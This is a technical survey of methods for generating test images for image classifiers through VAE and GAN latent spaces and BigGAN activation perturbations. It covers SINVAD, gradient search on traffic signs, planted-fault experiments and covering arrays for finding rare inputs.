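Byun and colleagues trained generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet. TaxiNet consists of runway images from an aerospace company, and its classifier must tell how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the centre line. The CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet generators did not produce realistic images reliably enough, so the tests cover only the digit (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST) classifiers, which had validation accuracies of 99.15 and 92.71 per cent. For each classifier, the program collected 1,000 failures by search and 1,000 by random sampling, and people then discarded those with an unrealistic image or a wrong label.

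| | Images generated | Time | Failures people accepted, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |

On MNIST, the search needed about 90 times fewer images than random drawing, but estimating the uncertainty made each one slow to process, and people rejected more than two thirds of the failures it found. The search produced 17 accepted failures per minute, compared with 116 for random drawing. Random drawing still produced about three times as many per minute after including the 1.7 seconds people took to check each digit. Byun and colleagues concluded that random drawing was the better method, at least with this fitness function.

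Even so, random sampling from the VAE is an inefficient way to find hard digits. It found a new failure about once in 300 images, whereas the same classifier got about one in 118 real validation images wrong. The VAE seems to have generated mostly typical digits, which the classifier handles well. People still rejected a third of the failures, so the requested label alone was not a reliable oracle.

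### SINVAD's three fitness functions

In *SINVAD* ("Search-based Input space Navigation using Variational Autoencoders"), Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) use an ordinary VAE without class labels. They extended the workshop paper into a journal article, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), adding a large human study and experiments on more data sets.

SINVAD encodes a real image $x_0$ and breeds variants of its latent vector. With $N(x)$ for the classifier's predicted class and $E$ for the encoder, the fitness of a variant's image $x$ is

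$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(x)=N(x_0),\\ \|E(x)-E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SINVAD searches for the image with the lowest fitness score. Images that keep the seed's class are useless, and among the rest, the one closest to the seed in latent space scores best, so the minimum is a boundary input. Zhao and colleagues searched a GAN's latent space for similar inputs, but they sampled at random within a range of distances, whereas SINVAD recombines its best candidates.

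For a targeted search, the fitness is infinite unless the classifier predicts one chosen class $t$. The third function looks for disagreement between two classifiers $N$ and $N'$, as DeepXplore does. Let $c$ be the class that $N'$ gives the seed. An image has infinite fitness if $N$ also assigns it to $c$. Otherwise, its distance from the seed is multiplied by

$$m=2+N_p(x)[c]-N'_p(x)[c],$$

where $N_p(x)[c]$ is the probability that $N$ gives to class $c$. If $N$ gives $c$ a probability of 0.1 and $N'$ gives it 0.9, then $m$ is 1.2. If both give it 0.1, $m$ is 2. The factor thus favours images on which the second classifier keeps its answer, without requiring it.

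### One round of the search

SINVAD creates each candidate in the first population by adding standard normal noise to every entry of the seed's latent vector. Its MNIST model uses 400-dimensional latent vectors, so the noise has a length of about 20, the same as a typical latent vector. Many of the first candidates therefore probably no longer belong to the seed's class, and later rounds move them back towards the seed.

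An invented latent vector with four entries is enough to show one round. Suppose that the seed is a 4 with the encoding (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8), and that encoding a decoded image gives back exactly the latent vector it came from. Each round keeps the ten best candidates. Two of them, both of which the classifier labels 9, are

- $A$ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4), at distance $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2}=1.00$ from the seed;
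- $B$ = (1.4, −1.0, 0.7, 0.8), at distance $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.5^2}=1.03$.

The program makes a child from them as follows:

1. Crossover cuts both vectors after the second entry and joins the first half of $A$ to the second half of $B$. The child is (0.5, −0.2, 0.7, 0.8) and differs from the seed in its second and third entries.
2. Mutation adds noise to these two entries. The mutation size is 0.1, so random draws of −0.6 and −0.2 change them by −0.06 and −0.02, which gives (0.5, −0.26, 0.68, 0.8).
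3. The program picks some entries at random and resets them to the seed's values. If it picks the third, the child becomes (0.5, −0.26, 0.2, 0.8).
4. The decoder draws the image and the classifier labels it. If the label is still 9, the fitness is 0.74, and the child is the new best candidate. If the label is 4, the fitness is infinite and the child drops out.

The reset in step 3 made the largest difference here, showing that the third entry did not need to change to cross the boundary. Kang and colleagues report that changing only the entries that matter speeds up the search significantly.

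When a round leaves the best fitness unchanged, the program multiplies the mutation size by 0.7, so 0.1 becomes 0.07 and then 0.049. It resets the size to 0.1 once the best fitness changes. Maryam and colleagues instead double the step when progress stalls. Their search has not yet found a failure and may need to go further out, whereas SINVAD has usually found misclassified images already and needs finer steps to get closer to the boundary. The pseudocode in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* differs from the accompanying explanation in places. For instance, it omits the mutation size from the line that adds the noise, and it would mutate the entries that still match the seed. The example above follows the explanation.

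### How close the images come to the boundary

The workshop paper has four research questions, on plausibility, closeness to the boundary, disagreement between classifiers and easily confused classes. To test plausibility, Kang and colleagues ran a simple hill climb twice, once on raw pixels and once on latent vectors. The search changed one entry at a time and kept changes that brought the image closer to a chosen level of "surprise", which measures how unusual the classifier's internal activations are compared with those for the training images. Both versions reached similar fitness, but in the few examples judged by eye, the pixel search produced static while the latent search produced something like a digit.

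For the second question, they generated 10,000 boundary images and ran the classifier on them with dropout on. Near a boundary, dropping a few neurons should often change the prediction. They summed the standard deviations of the class probabilities. A classifier that switched at random between full certainty in one class and full certainty in another would score about 1. SINVAD's MNIST images scored 0.7456, and the ordinary test images scored 0.1365. On a second data set, the scores were 0.7853 and 0.0202. The paper calls this data set CIFAR-10 beside the results but SVHN where it describes the experiments.

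Dropout is an indirect check on a classifier's boundary because it disturbs the classifier itself. In the journal version, Kang and colleagues replaced it with the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which is 0 exactly on the boundary.

| Data set | Gap, SINVAD images | Gap, test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0638 | 0.9957 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1330 | 0.9186 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.0423 | 0.1953 |

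ImageNet-32 consists of the ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels. The small gap for its real images shows that the classifier was already unsure about most of them, so getting near a boundary was a much smaller achievement than on MNIST. The ImageNet-32 figure is also based on 200 generated images, compared with 10,000 for each of the other sets.

For the third question, SINVAD searched for images of house numbers on which a nine-layer network and VGG-19, a larger standard network, disagreed. Kang and colleagues suggest that a tester who found many such images with grey backgrounds could infer that one network has trouble with grey backgrounds. They show a few examples and call the results far from conclusive.

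### What people saw

The human study in the journal version used MNIST and EMNIST, a similar set of handwritten letters. For each, Kang and colleagues took 100 seed images and made three boundary images from every seed: one with SINVAD, one with FGSM and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack, another method that changes pixels. About 300 people per data set rated how much each image resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the class across the boundary, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

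$$5-|\text{target rating}-\text{source rating}|.$$

An image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1. One rated 3 for both scores 5.

Of the four images compared for each seed, including the seed itself, SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55 per cent of the MNIST seeds and 58 per cent of the EMNIST seeds. Its advantage over FGSM was small to medium. On MNIST, a SINVAD image was about 26 percentage points more likely to score higher than an FGSM image than to score lower. People also took slightly longer over SINVAD's digits (7.20 seconds) than over FGSM's (6.90) or real ones (6.13).

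Kang and colleagues did not ask participants directly whether an image looked realistic. They checked this indirectly by adding the two ratings together, since static should get a low rating for both classes. On MNIST the average sum was 6.12 for SINVAD and 6.24 for real digits, and on EMNIST it was 6.55 and 6.44. These sums rule out static, which would score close to 2. They are a weaker measure of drawing quality, because a clean shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 could get the same sum as a clumsy one that slightly resembles both.

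Kang and colleagues count it as a success when people find the generated images confusing. They reason that a search over raw pixels can exploit quirks of the classifier, changing its prediction with noise that leaves the digit as it was. If the search can reach only realistic images, and the classifier is good at those, it can confuse the classifier only with images that would also confuse a person. So, they argue, if people find the images confusing, the latent space must match what people regard as realistic.

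That may well be right, but it makes the images poor evidence of mistakes, because an image that people cannot classify is ambiguous. The FGSM images are better evidence, since people still mostly saw the seed's class in them. SINVAD's images are better suited to another task that Kang and colleagues mention, checking whether the boundary lies where people would expect it.

### Counting successful searches

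Targeted searches often fail because every candidate has infinite fitness until one happens to land in class $t$, so selection has no basis for choosing between them. For the fourth question of the workshop paper, Kang and colleagues used the success rate itself as a measurement, which does not depend on the label of any single image. Their class escape rate is the share of searches from one class that reach another. They made 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits, and the differences between pairs were much clearer than in the test set, where a good classifier makes too few errors to compare.

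To test whether the escape rate detects real faults, they swapped a proportion $\alpha$ of the labels of two classes in the training data and trained a new classifier for each $\alpha$. The journal version does this for three pairs of digits that are rarely confused, such as 0 and 1, and for three ImageNet-32 pairs, such as spiders and Siamese cats. With up to 10 per cent of labels swapped, the escape rate on MNIST had an average correlation of 0.877 with $\alpha$, compared with 0.525 for the test-set error rate. On ImageNet-32 the figures were 0.829 and 0.454. With 20 per cent or more swapped, the test set detected the problem about as well as the escape rate did.

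This is probably the strongest result for SINVAD. The experimenters knew what the fault was, and the searches revealed it sooner than the test set did. An individual search may well have ended in a real 1 or an ambiguous shape, but that was equally possible for every classifier in the comparison. However, the method needs a baseline. The experiment subtracts the escape rate of a classifier trained on clean labels, which a developer who suspects bad labels does not usually have.

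### Gradient search for traffic signs

Speth, Jasper and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented a faster search at a testing workshop in April 2025. Their paper, *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, uses a conditional VAE, as Byun and colleagues do, but replaces the particle swarm with the classifier's gradients. Their main data set is GTSRB, about 39,000 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, at 64×64 pixels. The latent vector has only 16 entries, which are meant to hold features that any sign can have, such as size and brightness, while the VAE receives the class as a separate input.

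The program draws each entry of a latent vector $z$ at random between −1 and 1 and then takes 20 steps of

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+0.05\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the image decoded from $z+\delta$ with the requested class. Every step moves each entry by 0.05 in the direction that makes the classifier worse, and the clipping keeps it within 0.5 of where it began. No entry ends up further than 1.5 from 0, so the vectors stay in the region where the decoder had plenty of training data.

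| Classifier | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, plain network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| GTSRB, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |
| MNIST, plain network | 0.21% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% |

The program made 86,000 images of signs in about seven minutes. For the plain GTSRB network, the failure rate was 99.9 per cent on "bicycles crossing", but 15.8 per cent on "stop" and 2.6 per cent on "no entry". Speth and colleagues attribute the low rates to the distinctive shape and colour of these two signs. Classes with few training images tended to fail more often, with some exceptions.

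The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished images, but each searched image takes 20 gradient steps, enough time to try at least 20 random images. For the plain GTSRB network, 20 random images would contain about 1.6 failures, compared with an average of 0.76 for one searched image. For the two MNIST classifiers, 20 random images would contain only about 0.05 failures, so the search is worth the extra computation. By this estimate, gradient search is worthwhile when the classifier is good enough that random failures are rare.

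All these rates are also valid only if every image shows the class the program requested. The check by Byun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because people accepted fewer than half as many of the digits found by search as of the random ones. Their search favoured uncertainty and this one works against the requested class, so both favour images that no longer fully show that class.

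The better evidence comes from a fault that Speth and colleagues planted. They trained classifiers on data in which images with bright edges had wrong labels, generated failures, and grouped them by their latent vectors. For the sign "no passing", with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong, one group of 385 failures lay at a distance of 0.41 from the average latent vector of images with bright edges, and its central image had a bright surround. For the classifier without the fault, every group was more than 1.09 away. The developer thus gets a description of what the failures have in common, which a list of single images does not provide. The test favoured the method because Speth and colleagues chose brightness knowing that the VAE encoded it. They note that their method cannot find a fault that depends on something the VAE has not learned.

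### Why VAE images blur

Speth and colleagues also tried CIFAR-100, small colour photographs in 100 classes, but all the reconstructed images were blurred, so they gave up testing classifiers on it. Byun and colleagues had the same trouble with CIFAR-10, where the objects were not always recognisable. Their generators had an FID of 8.80 on MNIST and 23.86 on Fashion-MNIST, but 91.49 on CIFAR-10 and 157.65 on TaxiNet.

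The blur follows from the way a VAE learns. In the usual version, the decoder outputs one value $\mu(z)$ per pixel, and training minimises the squared difference from the original image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the best possible decoder for a fixed encoder:

$$\mu^*(z)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z],$$

the average of all images that could have led to the latent vector $z$. Suppose that two striped shirts share a latent vector, and that a certain pixel is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. If the decoder outputs 0, the squared errors are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If it outputs 0.5, both errors are 0.25. Training therefore prefers grey, and the stripes disappear. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) illustrates this averaging on MNIST with latent vectors of only two numbers, which force many different digits to share a code.

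Blur affects fine detail most. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) explains that most of the variation in natural images lies in large, smooth patches, which dominate the squared error. Reproducing fur or lettering accurately therefore reduces the error only slightly. Digits have hardly any such detail, which is one reason VAE-based testing has worked best on them.

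One remedy is to change the decoder's assumed variance $\gamma$. The reconstruction error enters the training objective as $\|x-\mu(z)\|^2/2\gamma$, so a small $\gamma$ penalizes errors more heavily and makes reconstructions sharper. Byun and colleagues learn $\gamma$ during training for this reason. But *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) notes that a model can reconstruct images sharply and still generate blurry ones. A small $\gamma$ also reduces the relative influence of the KL term, so the encodings may no longer fill the region from which the program draws new vectors. A search needs both good reconstruction and good generation, since it begins at a reconstruction and then moves away from it.

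### Choosing a VAE for testing

Kang and colleagues recommend checking a VAE by passing the test set through it and counting how many of the reconstructed images the classifier still gets right. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks did slightly better than convolutional ones. The size of the latent vector made little difference as long as it had at least about ten entries. With fewer, the VAEs preserved ordinary digits but not unusual ones, and different small models turned the same odd 7 into a 3, a 9 or a 4. Accuracy also began to fall once the latent vector had more entries than the image has pixels. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a small vector within that range because searching it is quicker. Byun and colleagues likewise found that using the smallest latent vector that preserved image quality was important for keeping the generated images realistic.

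Photographs need a much larger model. On a ten-class selection from ImageNet-32, the classifier was right on 67.4 per cent of the original images, 32.6 per cent of those reconstructed by a simple VAE, and 59.5 per cent of those reconstructed by a very deep VAE. Training the deep model can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Kang and colleagues used one that others had trained. Even this model's reconstructions introduce errors before the search begins, and a tester who compares predictions with those on the original photographs would count these errors as failures found by the search. It is safer to discard every seed whose reconstruction the classifier already gets wrong.

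A sharper VAE still reproduces the proportions of its training data. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face data set with few people of one ethnicity. A VAE trained on it would rarely generate such faces, so a tester could miss that the classifier does badly on them. CIT4DNN, a later system, samples a VAE's latent space in systematic combinations to reach rare images.

Newer test generators use the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a learned codebook before decoding. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) adopts it for its better reconstructions. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) use it in LATTE, a system they tested on five data sets, including ImageNet. LATTE encodes a seed and an "anchor", a real image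 from another class. It then moves the seed's latent vector a set distance towards the anchor's, rounds the result to the codebook, and decodes it. LATTE repeats this with many anchors, each giving a different direction and one image, without rounds of selection.

Duan and colleagues report finding more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier latent-space methods such as SINVAD. But moving an image of a 4 towards a 9 can change which digit it shows, even if the image is sharp. They measure how far each image is from its seed in a representation space and treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not necessarily an error.

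## Perturbing the internal features of a large image generator

Most of the experiments so far used digits, clothing, traffic signs or other small images. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, used 512×512-pixel ImageNet pictures, which contain about a thousand times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit. They took a generator that other researchers had trained and changed the values computed inside it as it made each picture, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Song and colleagues had changed only the input to their generators. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) had introduced the method in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, with more detail on the search and a human check of the labels.

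### What the layers of the generator control

The generator is BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained on ImageNet (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, 2018). At 128×128 pixels it reached an FID of 7.4, improving on the previous best of 18.65. BigGAN is a conditional GAN, so its input is a latent vector $z$ and a class label $y$. The discriminator also receives the label during training, so the generator is not rewarded for a realistic palace when the label is "volcano", because no real image with that label looks like a palace.

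A convolutional generator builds its picture from coarse to fine. The early layers work on a small grid of positions, with many numbers at each, and later layers enlarge the grid and fill in detail. In a 512×512 picture, each position on a 4×4 grid corresponds to a patch of 128×128 pixels, so a change there can move a roof or flatten a mountain. In the last layers, a change at one position affects only a few neighbouring pixels and can alter their texture or colour.

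Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found this division in a GAN with 14 convolutional layers that generates pictures of scenes. They compared where each unit (one channel of a layer's output) was active in a picture with where a separate network located objects. Almost none of the first layer's units matched anything a person would name. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. In a generator of church pictures, switching off more tree units removed more trees but left the buildings in place.

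Changing the layers that control objects can also change the image's class. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019), changing the middle layers of a scene generator turned a bedroom into a living room. Restricting a search to certain layers controls the kind of change, but doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies.

### The search

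The numbers that a layer outputs are its activations. Write the generator as a sequence of layers $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Dunn and colleagues add a perturbation $p_i$ to the output of each layer before the next layer receives it:

$$a_0=z+p_0,\qquad a_i=g_i(a_{i-1})+p_i.$$

The final image is $x=a_n$. When every $p_i$ is zero, $x$ is the image the generator normally produces from $z$ and $y$, which serves as the seed. If only $p_0$ may change, the method reduces to a search of the latent space.

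The search is targeted. With $f_k(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $t$ for the target class, it minimises

$$L(p)=\max_{k\neq t}f_k(x)-f_t(x)+c.$$

The search succeeds when $L$ falls below zero, meaning the target class leads every other class by more than the margin $c$. Suppose the tester asks for a palace, the target is "castle" and $c$ is 0.1. If the classifier scores the seed 0.70 for palace and 0.20 for castle, the loss is 0.60. If it scores an altered picture 0.40 for palace and 0.55 for castle, the loss is −0.05 and the search stops. Because of the margin, these images lie slightly beyond the decision boundary, whereas SINVAD searches for inputs at the boundary.

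One run goes as follows:

1. Choose a class $y$ and a target $t$, draw a random $z$ and generate the seed. Discard it if the classifier doesn't predict $y$.
2. Compute $L$, then trace its gradient back through the classifier and the generator to every entry of every $p_i$.
3. Move all these entries a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.
4. If the whole perturbation, taken as one long vector, now exceeds the current size limit, scale it down to the limit. Then raise the limit slightly.
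5. Generate the new image. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $L$ is negative, and store the image with $y$ as the expected answer.

The gradient thus determines where the change goes, within the layers that the tester allows. The rising limit in step 4 comes from the 2020 version, where it starts at 1 and grows by 3 per cent plus 0.1 after each step, reaching about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. Raising it faster would find failures sooner, but with larger changes. The objective in the 2021 version has no penalty on the perturbation's size, because the perturbation starts at zero and was still acceptably small when the search succeeded. A test took 0.8 minutes on average on a machine with one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

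The 2020 version also multiplies each perturbation by the typical spread of the activation it changes. A shift of 0.5 is modest for a neuron that varies between −1 and 1, but it would push one that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 far outside the range of values the next layer received in training.

### Does the picture still show the requested class?

The classifier's expected answer is the class requested from the generator, as in the work of Song and colleagues and Byun and colleagues. This answer is correct only if the altered image still shows that class.

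For the 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues asked one person, who did not know the purpose, to judge the pictures. The person could answer that a picture showed the requested class, showed something else, had unclear content, or showed nothing meaningful. Dunn and colleagues reported in their 2021 paper that around 80 per cent of these tests kept their label. But the person saw an altered picture only after accepting its seed, so this figure apparently leaves out the seeds that never showed the right class. Among the sixteen randomly drawn examples printed in the 2020 paper, the person rejected two seeds, which should have shown velvet and a spotted salamander, and one altered picture, a Komodo dragon that the search had pushed towards "overskirt".

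Another reason not to apply the 80 per cent figure to the later experiments is that they used more similar classes. In 2020 the program drew the target class at random from the thousand, so a typical search went from "volcano" to "goldfish", and a darker sky and some lava would not make a volcano look like a fish. The 2021 experiments used pairs such as wolf and husky, or coffee mug and cup, where a much smaller change may be enough for people to assign the image to the other class. Even when the classes are dissimilar, a search can make the image resemble the target. One search from "mountain tent" to "Norwich terrier" added a rock formation described in the caption as "suspiciously dog-shaped".

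### Robustness to pixels and to shapes

The 2020 paper tests four ImageNet classifiers. Two of them, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B4, had ordinary training. ResNet50 is a standard network with 76.2 per cent accuracy, and EfficientNet-B4, with 85.2 per cent, was among the most accurate then available. The other two are ResNet50s with adversarial training, one on pixel changes of limited Euclidean size (the square root of the summed squared changes) and the other on changes of at most 4/255 to any colour value. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was lower, at 57.9 and 55.5 per cent respectively.

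When the search could perturb all layers, it reached the random target class for over 80 per cent of the seeds with every classifier. Dunn and colleagues then restricted it to six layers at a time, with at least 240 examples for each combination. The table gives the mean size of the successful perturbations, excluding images that the judge rejected.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
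|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained on Euclidean changes | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained on per-value changes | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the classifiers much harder to fool with changes to the generator's last six layers, which affect texture and other fine detail, but about three times easier to fool with changes to the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mostly on texture. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on shapes and layout, including accidental regularities in them. The lower accuracy of these two classifiers may also contribute, since Zhao and colleagues had found that less accurate digit classifiers failed after shorter moves. On MNIST, adversarial training made no difference against changes in the early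 layers.

These perturbation sizes are not the smallest that would work. The search over all layers includes perturbations of the middle six alone, yet for three of the four classifiers it found a larger perturbation than the search restricted to those six. Comparing classifiers within a column is still informative because the search was the same for each.

### Eight planted faults

To check whether the tests reveal a known fault, Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two classes by an irrelevant feature. For one classifier, they collected several hundred pictures of castles and palaces and labelled each "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They confirmed with held-out photographs that the classifier had learned the wrong rule. The program made 200 tests for each of eight such classifiers, half in each direction, changing only the first six of BigGAN's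 18 layers.

A test counted as detecting the fault if the irrelevant feature visibly changed in the direction the planted rule predicted. For example, when a palace became a "castle", the sky had to become cloudier.

| Planted rule (first class / second class) | Detected, first to second | Detected, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow / husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky / castle under clouds | 67% | 73% |
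| Screen switched on / monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down / ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle right / cup, handle left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp in strong colours / volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in / golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves / lemon without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The results for oranges and lemons show that the tests depend on the generator. Many tests removed leaves from around an orange, but few put leaves around a lemon, probably because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves around them. Dunn and colleagues also suspect that the weaker results in general arose partly because some classifiers had learned a different shortcut from the one intended.

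This is a better use of generated images than counting misclassifications, because it depends less on each picture's label. If a classifier stops calling a building a palace when clouds are added, it may be wrongly relying on the sky, whether or not the building looks realistic. The two pictures also show a developer what to correct in the training data.

However, Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, knowing which feature to look for, and they give no corresponding percentages for a classifier without the planted fault. Some of the skies would probably have clouded over anyway, since castles in ImageNet may well appear under grey skies more often than palaces do. Associations like this can't easily explain rates of 67 to 94 per cent, but they could easily explain the 15 per cent for a mug's handle, and without a baseline it is unclear how much of that rate comes from the fault.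 Speth and colleagues later planted a fault in a traffic-sign classifier and also ran the same analysis on a classifier without it.

On the ordinary EfficientNet-B4, the program made at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes, but the changes followed no rule that a person could describe. Dunn and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on features people don't use. Some of the pairs are near-synonyms, such as "screen" and "monitor" or "coffee mug" and "cup", so a failing test for them may reflect a fault in the classifier or merely an arbitrary line between two ImageNet labels.

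### In what sense the faults were undetectable

The title's claim is about other automatic testers, especially those that change pixels. A pixel search could also make the biased classifier call a palace a castle, but the picture would look the same, so the developer would learn nothing about skies. Dunn and colleagues put the detection rate of existing methods on the planted faults at zero, but they reached that figure by argument, without running those methods on these classifiers. Their argument is sound for pixel changes too small to see.

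They ran two comparisons on the ordinary classifiers. The first measured how far 1,000 tests lay from their seeds. Pixel-based testers on ImageNet typically allow a Euclidean distance of up to 3, or a change of up to 16/255 in any value, and every test exceeded both limits by a wide margin. Testers that keep to these limits therefore cannot produce these images from the same seeds.

A different image might still expose the same fault, so the other comparison used the two adversarially trained ResNet50s. If both kinds of test revealed the same weakness, training against pixel changes should help equally against both. The tests were made for an ordinary classifier, and the table shows how many of them the two robust ones got right.

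| Tests made for | Robust classifier trained on | Pixel tests right | Feature tests right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Euclidean changes | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | per-value changes | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Euclidean changes | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | per-value changes | 32% | 22% |

The robust classifiers did almost as well on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4 as on real photographs. They did half as well on the feature tests, which supports the claim that the two methods find different faults. The gap is much smaller for the ResNet50 tests. Both gaps would be easier to interpret if we knew the robust classifiers' accuracy on the unaltered seeds. Some of the "wrong" answers must come from pictures that no longer show the requested class.

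The experiments don't compare this method with earlier searches of a GAN's input, its closest competitors, even on the planted faults. Dunn and colleagues argue that activations give access to many more features than the input does, which is plausible, but searching BigGAN's input might well have clouded a sky too. Ordinary photographs could also reveal the planted faults, since held-out photographs had confirmed each one before the search began. Unlike the generated tests, though, that check required knowing which feature to vary.

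### What the method needs

The method works on large images with a thousand possible classes, and the 2020 experiments drew their classes from the whole list. But the planted faults cover only sixteen classes, in pairs. Much of the progress came from BigGAN, so someone testing a classifier of medical scans, for example, would first need a class-conditional scan generator of similar quality.

The search also needs the gradients of the classifier under test, so the tester must have the network's weights, and every operation in the network must be differentiable. SINVAD and the program by Maryam and colleagues need only the classifier's outputs, so they can test a classifier that runs on someone else's server. Gradients make a search over so many activations practical, because one backward pass gives the direction in which to change each of them. Without gradients, a tester could change one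 activation at a time and observe the output, but this takes an extra image and an extra query for each activation.

Later systems reduce that work by changing fewer numbers. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which works on StyleGAN, a generator whose layers each receive their own list of control numbers. Detect normally uses gradients to find the control numbers that most affect the classifier. It can also estimate each number's effect by adding a small amount $\Delta$ to it, regenerating the image and dividing the change in the classifier's output by $\Delta$. This option doesn't need the classifier's gradients, but the tester still needs access to the inside of the generator. Dunn's doctoral thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*, pairs the activation search with a second approach,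 training the generator itself to produce failures. GASTeN also takes this second approach.

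## CIT4DNN and RBT4DNN for rare and specified inputs

SINVAD and the activation search by Dunn and colleagues look for images at or just beyond the classifier's decision boundary. A tester may also want to know how a classifier handles a particular kind of image, wherever it lies relative to that boundary. Very thick 7s, for example, are rare in MNIST. If the classifier recognises one with 99 per cent confidence, the image is far from the boundary, but the test is still useful because an ordinary test set contains so few of them.

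*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. Its program finds rare images by their position in a VAE's latent space. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester describe the wanted images in words.

### Covering combinations of latent ranges

CIT stands for combinatorial interaction testing, which software testers use for programs with too many settings to try every combination. They choose a small number $t$ and make sure that, for any $t$ settings, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test.

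CIT4DNN treats each entry of the latent vector as a setting. VAE training pulls the encodings towards a standard normal distribution, so the program can divide each entry's values into ranges of equal probability. With three ranges, the cuts fall at −0.43 and 0.43, which gives a low (L), a middle (M) and a high (H) range. A latent vector with three entries then has $3^3=27$ combinations. If the tester only wants every pair of ranges to occur, nine tests are enough:

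| Test | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L |
| 2 | L | M | M |
| 3 | L | H | H |
| 4 | M | L | M |
| 5 | M | M | H |
| 6 | M | H | L |
| 7 | H | L | H |
| 8 | H | M | L |
| 9 | H | H | M |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. For example, $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both high in test 7. At least nine tests are needed, because two entries have nine pairs of values and each test covers only one. A table like this is a covering array of strength $t=2$.

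The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of latent entries. Dola and colleagues divide each of their MNIST model's nine latent entries into 20 ranges, which gives 512 billion full combinations. A covering array of strength 3 needed 14,658 tests. The program builds the array greedily, adding rows that cover many combinations not yet covered.

To turn a row into an image, the program draws each entry at random from its range and decodes the resulting vector. Test 3 might give (−0.9, 0.6, 1.4). All entries have the same distribution and ranges, so swapping the columns of a covering array produces another valid array, which provides more tests with little computation. A tester can also reuse the array with any VAE that has the same number of latent entries.

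### Rare inputs as shells in latent space

A vector with many entries drawn from a standard normal distribution is very unlikely to be extremely short or extremely long. Its length follows the chi distribution, so the program can convert a probability into a pair of lengths. Dola and colleagues treat the central 99 per cent of lengths as typical. Their rarest region lies outside the central 99.99 per cent but inside the central 99.9999 per cent.

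Normal vectors with nine entries have lengths from about 1.3 to 4.9. The rare region consists of two shells, one with lengths from about 5.95 to 6.8 and the other from about 0.44 to 0.75. The inner shell is an odd choice for finding unusual images, because the decoder probably turns its vectors into very typical digits. Vectors that short are rare only because there is so little space near the origin, where the probability density is highest. Fewer of the tests come from this shell, because only 12 of the 20 ranges come close enough to zero.

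A vector drawn from a row's ranges can miss the shell. In an example with two latent entries, Dola and colleagues want a length between 2.898 and 3.255, and a row requires $z_1$ between −0.67 and 0 and $z_2$ between 0.67 and 3.255. If the drawn vector is too short, the program writes $s_1=z_1^2$ and $s_2=z_2^2$ and asks a constraint solver for values with

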